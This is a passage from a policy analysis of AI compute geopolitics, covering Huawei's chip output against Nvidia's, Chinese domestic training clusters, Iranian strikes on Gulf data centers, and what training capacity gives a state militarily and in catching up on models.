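The total is 1.5 million chips, the same number that the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected to ship. After adjusting for performance, Epoch AI estimates 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei makes just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range. If Huawei accounts for about 80% of domestic production, as Epoch AI assumes, all Chinese chip makers together reach almost 5% of Nvidia's output.

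For 2028, Epoch AI counts only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. It uses a forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will devote 100,000 wafers a month to this memory by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Huawei would get about two thirds of the memory, enough for about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 1% of Nvidia's expected output.

Huawei's shares of 4% and 1% aren't directly comparable, because only the first includes foreign memory and the slower Chinese kind. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its share would double from about 0.5% in 2026 to 1% in 2028. With both kinds of Chinese memory, Huawei can make about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Its 2028 share could therefore be higher than 1% if it keeps using the slower memory, although its published plans don't include this.

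On these figures, an American power shortage would have to be extremely severe for China to catch up. Suppose Nvidia makes 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and 72% of them are meant for the United States, in line with the country's share of compute since 2022. Huawei's 1 million would match the new American capacity only if at least 98% of the American chips had no power. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it got at home, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it could make 11 million. Even then, about 85% of the American chips would have to lack power. Their owners would probably send them to Canada or the Gulf long before the shortage became that severe.

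The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep the export controls, reached a similar result with assumptions meant to favor Huawei. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time, and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's output that year would still be only 2% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make 800,000 chips in 2025. Huawei's output has stayed small relative to Nvidia's because Nvidia is growing quickly too.

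China's plans for memory could change this by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year if Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month by then and use 30% of them for high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calls this assumption optimistic, and the resulting output is still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. But chip makers worldwide had sold only about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025. If Huawei reached that output, China could carry out very large training runs at home, and its electricity would matter much more.

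The circuits themselves are harder to improve. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, and TSMC fits 224 million with the process for Nvidia's Rubin. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC probably can't do much better before 2030. Huawei could use larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of phone processors with an area of 137 mm² work, the share of 800 mm² dies that work at the same defect rate is:

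0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 0.12

Only about one in eight dies would be usable, which is probably why Huawei shrank the dies in its newest AI chip from about 665 mm² to 400 mm².

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack two layers of circuits, which it expects to do in AI chips from 2030. Nvidia will probably have stacked chips in 2028, with denser circuits in each layer than Huawei's. In September 2026 Huawei presented a faster schedule for its next chips, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, still think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

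### What domestic clusters have done

The largest cluster that China describes as fully domestic is Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou. The supercomputer maker Sugon completed it in July 2026 with 100,000 AI cards, using processors from Hygon and other Chinese companies. 陈 (2026) also reports in the state newspaper article *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* that Sugon has started work on a second system of the same size. So China has domestic chips besides Huawei's and can connect them in large numbers.

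The number of cards is a poor measure of computing power. If Sugon's cards were as good as the chips at Horinger, the cluster would have about 72,000 H100-equivalents, but they may be better or worse. More than 70 applications had run on 10,000 cards, a tenth of the machine. The examples Sugon highlighted were scientific simulations of proteins, water molecules and turbulence, rather than a language model trained on all 100,000 cards. A frontier developer would need a large part of the system for months, but it is also open to universities, companies and individual users (Wang and Ma, 2026, *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*).

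*China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) reports on a visit to the Sugon 8000 cluster for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Li argues that power may be one of the biggest deciding factors in the AI race, because a country's weakest input limits its progress and in the United States that input is electricity. By the same logic, China's weakest input is chips. Li also reports that Sugon 8000 could meet 5–10% of China's demand for tokens if it were used only for inference. If so, Chinese inference still runs on a fairly small amount of hardware.

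The best evidence that domestic chips can train a large model comes from Meituan, a food delivery company. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* reports that the company trained the model of that name on more than 35 trillion tokens without having to go back to an earlier saved copy. It used more than 50,000 Chinese chips and none from Nvidia, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM*. LongCat has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per weight in use and token:

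6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Cunningham finds Meituan's account technically feasible. The final run would have taken about 33 days on 50,000 older Ascend 910B-class chips. Meituan hasn't disclosed how long the run actually took or how much time was lost to failures. The run shows that domestic clusters can handle training on this scale, but it didn't produce a frontier model. The finished model performs about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

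A stronger Chinese model would need more computation. Cunningham estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is closer to the frontier, took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. On 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, the final run would last about 49 days, or 33 to 146 days depending on failures and efficiency. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could theoretically finish it in five days. The final run may be only a fifth of the total work, so a developer would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascends for much of a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so one such project would use between a sixth and a third of that supply. China could therefore train a few models like K3 on its own chips, but this would leave fewer for other developers and for inference.

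DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascends for some of the training of V4, released in April 2026. Huawei didn't specify whether this was the long initial run or the later refinement, which is mostly inference. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still keep their Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

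That division of labor gives China an indirect way to turn electricity into training capacity. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for inference and has no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode (2026). In inference, about three of these chips do the work of one GB300, so the cluster would match roughly 50,000 GB300s. If DeepSeek had that many Nvidia chips serving users, it could move them to training, where they would do the work of 400,000 to 500,000 Ascends. The benefit ends once a company has moved all its Nvidia chips to training.

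### Training in other countries

Chinese developers also rent Nvidia chips that foreign companies have installed in countries such as Malaysia. This gives China about as much computing power as its own factories do. Through foreign clouds, Chinese companies have access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Huawei's total output for 2026 is 880,000. Some of the rented chips probably serve users outside China instead of training models.

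The DayOne Nusajaya campus in Johor, Malaysia, has 584,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, seven times as much as Horinger. Epoch AI also tracks a second DayOne site nearby, at Kempas. It isn't publicly known how much of either site Chinese companies use.

Chinese companies that train models in Johor go there because they lack chips, not electricity, and they accept the risk that a foreign government could shut the site down. They may soon lose the chips they rent there, because Washington moved in November 2026 to restrict remote access, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. If the restriction works, Chinese developers could lose more computing power than Huawei makes in a year.

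### What would show that electricity had become decisive

For electricity to decide the race, Chinese developers would need to have enough chips while American developers lacked the power to run theirs. Several results by the end of 2028 would point in that direction:

| What to watch | Situation in late 2026 | Sign that electricity decides |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output with Chinese memory | About 2% of Nvidia's | Well over 10% |
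| Huawei's exports of AI chips | On hold | Large exports after Chinese customers have all they want |
| Training at leading Chinese developers | Nvidia chips for the most important runs | Domestic chips by choice |
| Chinese use of chips abroad | Growing | Companies return home while they can still rent Nvidia chips |
| American developers | Most new chips still go to the United States | Large numbers of chips wait for power or go abroad |

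Huawei's exports are a useful sign of whether China has enough AI chips, because a company with plenty of chips has good reason to sell them abroad. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei couldn't yet meet demand in China.

If Chinese companies leave Malaysia because of American rules, their departure could easily be misread as evidence about electricity. An excellent Chinese model won't settle whether China can turn electricity into training capacity, since its developer may have rented Nvidia chips, distilled an American model or found a more efficient design.

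VNET's campus in Ulanqab is the first good test of whether China can turn electricity into training capacity. Epoch AI expects it to grow from 221 MW to 700 MW by the third quarter of 2027, with 388,000 H100-equivalents. Filling it would take roughly 350,000 more Ascend 910Cs, but Huawei is likely to use up its stockpile of foreign memory for that chip in 2026. If the campus fills on time with Chinese chips, Huawei will have found more memory than Epoch AI expects. If it has power but remains partly empty, a shortage of chips is still limiting China's training capacity.

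DeepSeek's planned site, also in Ulanqab, is to have about 1 GW of power capacity and could start partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. At the power per chip that Epoch AI expects at Horinger, the 160,000 Ascend chips would use less than 300 MW. The rest of the site will need several hundred thousand more chips, and TechNode reports that even the timing of the first 160,000 depends on how many Huawei can make.

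## How exposed training sites abroad are to attack

A company that trains models abroad relies on the host country's air defenses as well as its laws. Most of the evidence on how much that matters comes from the 2026 war with Iran. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, Iranian drones damaged three data centers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

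### The damage to Amazon's sites

Drones hit two buildings in the UAE directly, and another struck near a third in Bahrain. AWS described structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). Water can ruin servers that an explosion doesn't reach, so a small drone can disable much more equipment than it hits.

AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of data centers kept separate so that one accident doesn't stop them all. Customers who need high reliability use more than one zone. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the drones disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once and impaired one in Bahrain, so the usual recovery plans failed. 404 Media reported that AWS told customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, ideally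 in Europe.

The damage lasted far longer than an ordinary outage:

| 2026 | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| March | Two of three zones down | One zone impaired |
| April | 37 services disrupted, billing suspended | Second zone disrupted, whole region offline |
| September | Data in one zone lost for good, repairs continuing on the other two | Data in the whole region lost for good |

The Emirati figures for April come from Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, and the account of the later losses comes from Markovic (2026), *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*. Most customers had moved elsewhere by then. AWS is replacing equipment in the UAE, but has promised its customers in Bahrain only another update in early 2027.

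In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iran claimed to have hit an Amazon site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Bahraini officials said they had intercepted the attack, and AWS's status page showed no change, according to International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026). The region was already offline, so the status page doesn't show whether the missiles hit. Just Security treats the attack as a hit.

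### Iran's reasons and its threat to Stargate UAE

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility for the March strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* argues that the AWS infrastructure used by Gulf banks and public services was also processing targeting data for American forces, and that Gulf governments had little say in this. If that is right, one customer's military work can make a commercial data center a target and put every other customer's services at risk.

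Microsoft's president has called for international rules to protect civilian data centers in wartime, like those that protect hospitals, according to MEPEI, a research institute on the Middle East. Such rules would be hard to apply to a site that serves both banks and an army, or to a frontier training cluster whose models are used by armed forces.

Iran later named other targets. The Revolutionary Guards listed 18 technology companies, including Nvidia, Oracle and G42, as "legitimate targets", according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). CSIS describes a list of 29 sites in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel.

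On April 3 an Iranian general released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus. The video showed a blurred satellite view of the desert and then a sharp night image of the site, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Tom's Guide reported that Iran would destroy energy and technology sites in the region, including those with American shareholders, if the United States attacked Iranian power plants. Iran was using the threat to deter attacks on its own electricity supply. It is not publicly known to have attacked the site since.

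Stargate UAE's location adds to the danger. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The base may improve air defenses in the area, but it also attracts more missile attacks.

### Why data centers are hard to defend

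The original plan for the Abu Dhabi campus covers 26 square kilometers, too large an area to hide from satellites. According to Brookings, disabling the cooling equipment, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, so an attacker doesn't have to reach the chips. Much of the cooling and power equipment usually stands outdoors, where it can release heat and connect to power lines.

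Some of the equipment at a training site is slow to replace. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put the average wait for a large power transformer in North America at more than two years. A company that lost its transformers could ship its chips elsewhere sooner, but only if it had power for them there.

Builders can use reinforced concrete, put servers underground, jam drones or shoot them down. Brookings warns that these measures are expensive and may still fail against repeated swarms of cheap drones. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the defenses stop 95% of drones and the attacker sends 60. The chance that at least one gets through is:

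1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Debris from a successful interception can still do damage. In Dubai, shrapnel from an intercepted aerial attack hit an Oracle building, according to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf.

Putting the servers underground protects the most expensive equipment, but a 1 GW site still has to release about 1 GW of heat at the surface, and its power plants and solar panels stay exposed. The site also depends on cables, and CSIS notes that the undersea cables linking Gulf data centers to Africa and Asia pass through the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. If these were cut, a training run could continue for a while on data stored at the site, but its engineers in California might lose contact with it.

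### What the risk costs

Many commercial insurance policies exclude war. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite an estimate that the price of $100 million of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, from about $260,000 before the war to $5 million, while insurers reduced the amounts they would cover.

Stargate UAE is to cost $30 billion. If the wartime price is for one year and applied to the whole site, the premium would be:

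5% × $30 billion = $1.5 billion a year

In the Carnegie model, electricity for a 1 GW site costs about $660 million a year at American prices. Insurance would cost more than twice that, and insurers would probably refuse to cover the whole sum.

The Carnegie war scenarios assume much lower premiums:

| | No war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | None | 6 months | 1 year |
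| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value of an Emirati site compared with an American one | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

Much of the loss comes from delay. In the same model, an American site loses 3.5% of its value if it opens six months late and 5.4% if it opens a year late. If the effect is similar in the UAE, delay accounts for about two thirds of the loss in the short war and half in the long one.

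The long-war scenario would be much more costly if insurance stayed at its peak price. The owner of a 100 MW site with a capital cost of $3 billion would pay $150 million a year instead of $30 million. Over twelve years, discounted at 6%, the extra $120 million a year is worth about $1 billion today, or a tenth of the site's value. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that some broader measures of financial risk in the Gulf have since stabilized, so few owners are likely to pay the peak price for that long.

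The UAE's peacetime advantage can pay for very little risk. It is worth about $350 million per 100 MW. A dollar a year for twelve years is worth $8.40 today at the same discount rate, so the yearly chance of losing the whole $3 billion site that would cancel the advantage is:

$350 million ÷ ($3,000 million × 8.4) ≈ 1.4%

Amazon's Bahrain region opened in 2019 and went completely offline about seven years later. One loss in seven years is about 14% a year, ten times the break-even rate. A single case from a different country is a poor basis for a forecast, but an investor would need to be confident that the danger in Abu Dhabi is far lower.

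The model's insurance line leaves out some of the harm war can do. The war disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, through which builders import materials, and some developers changed their rules on working in person. Foreign engineers can also leave more easily than local ones, and Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated in the country, compared with nearly 70% in the United States.

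### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. In September 2026, four people told Reuters that the 5 GW project would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering underground buildings and might put the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The redesign would also include interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling systems.

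G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details. Reuters couldn't establish how close the new plan was to completion or how it would affect costs and deadlines. The Straits Times reports that the first phase should go ahead at the original site, with some added protection from air attack.

That phase has stayed close to its schedule. G42 has finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW, as Nagraj reported on December 8. It is starting to test their systems and preparing to build the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Finishing the buildings does not mean the cluster works yet, but the delay so far looks shorter than the six months in the short-war scenario.

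Spreading a training run across many sites would slow it only slightly. A 1,000 km fiber ring would be long enough to link many sites in the UAE. With links as fast as those in Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW run, exchanging results around such a ring would lengthen the run by about 4%.

Reliability is a bigger problem. Because the sites depend on one another's results, losing one stops the whole run until engineers remove it and restart. Suppose each site has a 2% chance of being knocked out in a given month. A single campus has a 2% chance of stopping, but with ten equal sites the chance that at least one fails is:

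1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

If training were split evenly across ten sites, losing one would remove only a tenth of the computing power, and the other nine could continue from the last saved copy of the model. The average loss would be the same as with a single site, but losing everything would be very unlikely if the sites failed independently. They might not, since an enemy can attack several sites on the same night, as Iran did in March.

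Dispersal also means more places to defend. Ten sites need ten sets of guards, substations and spare cooling systems, and short-range air defenses at one can't protect another 100 km away. If the 5 GW were split equally, each site would still need 500 MW, more than twice the capacity of the campus's first two buildings. Finding ten good grid connections could take longer than finding one. A six-month delay alone would cancel the UAE's 3.5% advantage, which comes largely from building quickly.

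### Whether the Gulf is now too dangerous

The war has made some customers and investors more cautious. AGSI reports that some clients in the Gulf began moving work to data centers in India. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favors a more restrained American foreign policy, finds that money is still coming in, but deals move more slowly and nobody considers Gulf projects low-risk anymore. CSIS argues that close ties to Washington may have made the Gulf states targets instead of protecting them. It notes that Iran attacked Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait less fiercely than the UAE, which had tied itself more closely to the United States and Israel.

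Others point out that the projects survived. Nine days after the first strikes, DGA Group's *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers* (2026) predicted that American-led investment would prove resilient in the long term. The Canadian investor Brookfield has confirmed a $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's state fund. OpenAI has pulled back from its foreign Stargate sites except Stargate UAE, the one that Iran threatened by name.

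This is good evidence that companies still want data centers in the Gulf, but weaker evidence that they consider the region safe. G42 began Stargate UAE in 2025, and a company that has already spent billions may finish a project it wouldn't start today. Later phases will be more informative because the companies can still cancel them. Gulf state funds also have national reasons to continue, and they may accept risks a private lender would refuse.

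The harm from an attack also depends on what the data center is used for. Amazon's damaged sites served banks, payment companies and other ordinary cloud customers, who could move to another region if they had backups. A developer training a model could also keep backups in another country. A full checkpoint, the saved state needed to resume training, is several times larger than the finished weights, but a fast line could still send one every day. An attack would then destroy at most a day's progress, though it could also destroy tens of thousands of scarce chips.

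The Gulf is therefore a reasonable place for inference, or for training that a developer could continue elsewhere, but a poor place for its only large training cluster. If the ratio of power to chips is the same as in Texas, the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would hold about 83,000 chips, and OpenAI could lose them all and still have most of its computing power. It would depend much more on the site if it moved several gigawatts of training there.

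### Whether American sites are safer

American data centers are out of range of the drones and missiles that Iran used against the Gulf. China and Russia have missiles that can reach them, but an attack on American soil would risk war with a nuclear power. The main physical danger in peacetime is sabotage. A few people with drones or explosives could damage the same exposed transformers and cooling units, and a site that generates its own electricity from gas may depend on one pipeline.

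A saboteur would find it harder than Iran did to keep attacking for months. The United States also has many sites. The largest, Colossus 2, has roughly 3% of the country's AI power capacity, assuming that capacity has grown 1.8-fold since the end of 2025. Losing it would hurt its owner, SpaceXAI, much more than it would hurt the country.

Distance doesn't protect a training site from cyberattack. Whether the site was in Texas or Abu Dhabi, an intruder who gained control of its cooling could force the operator to shut down the chips. MEPEI cites figures from Help AG, an Emirati security company, that attempted cyberattacks on the UAE rose from around 200,000 a day to as many as 700,000 as tensions grew. Help AG sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in reporting high numbers, and its count doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. American companies are also obvious targets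 for Iranian hackers, so training in the United States wouldn't have avoided this risk.

Data centers can also fail by accident. The Tony Blair Institute gives the example of a fire in South Korea that stopped AI applications there. Keeping copies and spare capacity at a distant site helps against fires, hackers and drones.

Some foreign sites are less exposed than those in the Gulf. Canada is about as far from hostile armies as the United States is, so a developer worried mainly about physical attack would have little reason to prefer Texas to Alberta. Finland, however, borders Russia, and South Korea is within range of North Korean missiles.

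## What power training capacity gives a state

Governments accept such dangers and spend public money on data centers because they expect computing power to bring military and political power. A state may host the chips, its companies may own them, or it may have authority over the developer that trains models on them. The United States has all three for most frontier training. Most other countries have one at best, and what they gain depends on which one they have.

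### Military and intelligence use

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that a country that trains and runs defense models at home keeps control of the models, the data and the security of the whole process. An army needs a copy of the model, permission to change it, and secure chips to run it on. A government usually gets the copy and the permission through its authority over the developer. Hosting a foreign developer's chips gives a government much less. For example, OpenAI's chips in Abu Dhabi don't give the Emirati army a copy of OpenAI's models. Any army can download a model with published weights, but it still needs chips of its own.

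*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares a country's total compute to the size of its air force, and its newest models to its latest generation of aircraft. It measures independence by the share of each that comes from domestic sources. If four of the ten units of compute a country uses are domestic and all five of its frontier models are foreign, it would score 40% on compute and zero on models. The comparison helps explain why borrowed capacity is risky, since an air force that flies from another country's carriers can lose access to them. It is less apt for the pace of change, because a generation of models lasts months rather than the decades a generation of fighters does. The paper also assumes that AI becomes an instrument of national power, so the paper's model is not evidence that it will.

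A country's soldiers may also be using a much older model than its best one. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, writes that American certification for secret-level systems can take over 12 months. He cites reports that American forces planned operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. If China were three months behind in developing models and its army took six months to approve one, Chinese forces would have the equivalent of a nine-month-old American model, while American forces would be using one that was 20 months old.

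Graylin gives no figures for Chinese approval times, so the six months are only an illustration. His argument is also weaker for intelligence agencies, because a model that finds flaws in foreign software can be useful within days, probably without the approval that a battle-planning system needs.

### Cutting others off

A government with authority over the owners of AI chips can put pressure on developers it doesn't control. A developer can close a customer's account, and the owner of the chips can refuse to renew the developer's lease. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 alone has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the computing power Anthropic used at the end of 2025, and its owner, SpaceXAI, develops competing models.

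Cutting off a country's access to AI models does less harm if its users have a good substitute. Graylin reports 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, which nobody can take back. A country that lost access to American models could switch to the best open one and fall a few months behind. It would suffer much more if it had no chips to run the substitute on. Hosting and owning chips therefore does more to protect a country from this threat than to help it threaten others.

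The comparison that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy make between large hosts and OPEC, the group of oil exporters, overlooks how much faster the world's stock of compute grows than its oil production. If a host shut down 5% of the stock and the rest kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world would make up the loss in:

ln(1 ÷ 0.95) ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.056 years ≈ 20 days

The threat of a shutdown is far weaker than the threat of an oil embargo, because the world could replace a 10% loss of chips in six weeks. A shutdown could still hurt, because chips are scarce and the price of renting them had already risen by about 30% by May 2026. The companies that lost their chips would also suffer for much longer than the world as a whole.

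Chipmakers are a better match for OPEC. There are few of them, customers have no good substitute, and a new factory takes years to build. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands hold that power and can use it without hosting a data center.

### Influence over the rules

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think the countries where the leading developers are based have the first claim on setting rules for AI. They expect countries that host the chips to have a substantial say too, for example over which safety tests a model must pass.

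A government's ability to regulate frontier AI seems to depend more on authority over developers or a large market than on having the chips. California has none of the five largest operating AI data centers, but many American developers have their headquarters there, and it has passed SB 53, a frontier AI law that applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute, but it regulates the models sold in its market.

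A country can also gain influence by giving its models away. Graylin writes that Chinese open models are becoming the usual basis for national AI projects in developing countries. The Chinese developers set those models' default behavior, even if the models run on chips in Malaysia or Kenya.

### How long a lead lasts

A country with more compute can train a better model first. Its rivals can catch up without more chips if researchers find ways to train equally good models with less computation.

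Algorithms have improved very fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in what models can do. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

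The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability about sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with the same methods at different sizes, to work out how much scores improve with extra compute. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods.

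Suppose one country has a seventh of another's compute, roughly China's position. If both use the same methods and neither adds chips, the smaller country can match the larger one's current best model after:

ln 7 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.09 years ≈ 13 months

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change in one assumption | Time to catch up |
|---|---|
| None | 13 months |
| Methods improve only twofold a year | 34 months |
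| Methods improve 50-fold a year | 6 months |
| New methods reach the smaller country six months late | 19 months |
| The smaller country has to find all new methods itself | 31 months |
| Training compute in both countries grows 4.5-fold a year | 7 months |
| The largest project in one country has only twice the compute of the largest in the other | 5 months |

The rate of improvement is the least certain number. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. At a rate of 1, the smaller country would never catch up without more chips.

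The seven-month figure is probably the best guess for countries that share methods, because both are adding chips. It also agrees with another result from Ho and colleagues. On their scale, seven times the compute is worth about 0.33 points, and the best models had been improving by 0.55 points a year, so the advantage equals about seven months of progress.

Sharing matters almost as much as the rate. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a country with less compute also finds new methods more slowly. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. With equal labor and a seventh of the compute, the smaller country's speed is:

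(1 ÷ 7)^0.45 ≈ 0.42

The smaller country would improve its methods at 42% of the larger country's speed, which gives the 31 months in the table. A large advantage in compute can therefore become an advantage in methods if developers keep their discoveries secret.

The calculation also assumes that a new method helps small and large training runs equally, which Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes evidence against this assumption from a comparison of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer cut the compute needed sixfold at about 10¹⁵ operations and 28-fold at 10¹⁷. If the saving kept growing at that rate, a country with a seventh of the compute would get only about half the benefit of such an invention, and one such invention would lengthen the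 13 months to about 17.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this at Anthropic. It concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At double speed, a seven-month lead covers as much progress as 14 months used to. If the follower doesn't get the same speedup, the lead will also grow.

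METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration in Anthropic's AI R&D. Tadepalli attributes less than half of it to AI, because Anthropic was also using more compute for research. Outsiders can't easily settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

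Graylin doubts that any lead will last, and points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended after four years. He estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. That is well below seven months, which could mean that Chinese developers have more compute than the national figures show, or that they have found another way to catch up.

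### What distillation explains

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer benefit from someone else's compute. The developer still has to train a capable model first, but it can skip some of the expensive trial and error that went into the stronger one.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Both have accused Chinese companies of doing so.

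Graylin defends distillation, writing that most developers distill their own models and one another's, including within the United States. The American company Cursor presented a coding model as its own that turned out to be adapted from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. He adds that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, which makes it hard to attribute most Chinese progress to copying. The papers show that Chinese developers can find methods themselves, but a company that does original research can also distill American models.

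The size of the gap doesn't show how much distillation matters. If smuggled and rented chips reduce the American compute advantage from sevenfold to fivefold, the expected lead falls from seven months to six. Distillation could then explain why the actual lead is three or four months shorter than that. But if the leading American developer had only twice the compute of the leading Chinese one, the expected lead would be two and a half months even without distillation. Epoch AI has not yet estimated how much compute individual Chinese developers use, so nobody outside the companies can say which case is closer to the truth.

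A developer can distill only a model it can access. An American company that used its best model only internally for six months would therefore delay copying by six months, but it would also give up six months of sales from that model.

### Training and inference

A state with more chips keeps an advantage even after others match the quality of its models. If two countries have equally good models and one has seven times the compute, it can run seven times as many AI agents to write software, search for security flaws or analyze satellite images. The United States could therefore still use AI on a much larger scale than China if China matched the best American model.

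Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference presumably comes from more efficient models and from chips better suited to inference.

Graylin also thinks that using AI matters more than inventing it, but he expects this to favor China. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users, and Chinese factories install 54% of the world's new industrial robots. Chinese developers charge about a tenth of American prices, and some of their small models run on a phone. Low prices and small models help most with tasks that a cheap model can do well. The United States still has an advantage in work that needs a large model running for hours, because that work takes a lot of chips.

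Inference is also getting harder to separate from training. A model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning are themselves inference, and AI agents that do research also run on inference chips. In the model that Tadepalli uses, seven times as much research labor with the same number of chips for experiments makes progress about 2.9 times as fast. A country with plenty of inference chips could therefore use some of them to improve its next AI model.

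Once rivals have similar models, inference compute probably matters more than training compute for military and economic strength. Training compute matters more if a lead of a few months can decide something, such as a cyberattack or the start of much faster AI research. In practice a state doesn't have to choose, since most AI chips can do either job.

### Caution and racing

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want democracies to keep a clear lead in the buildout because they think a close race pushes democracies to take fewer safety precautions. They don't want the buildout to be faster overall.

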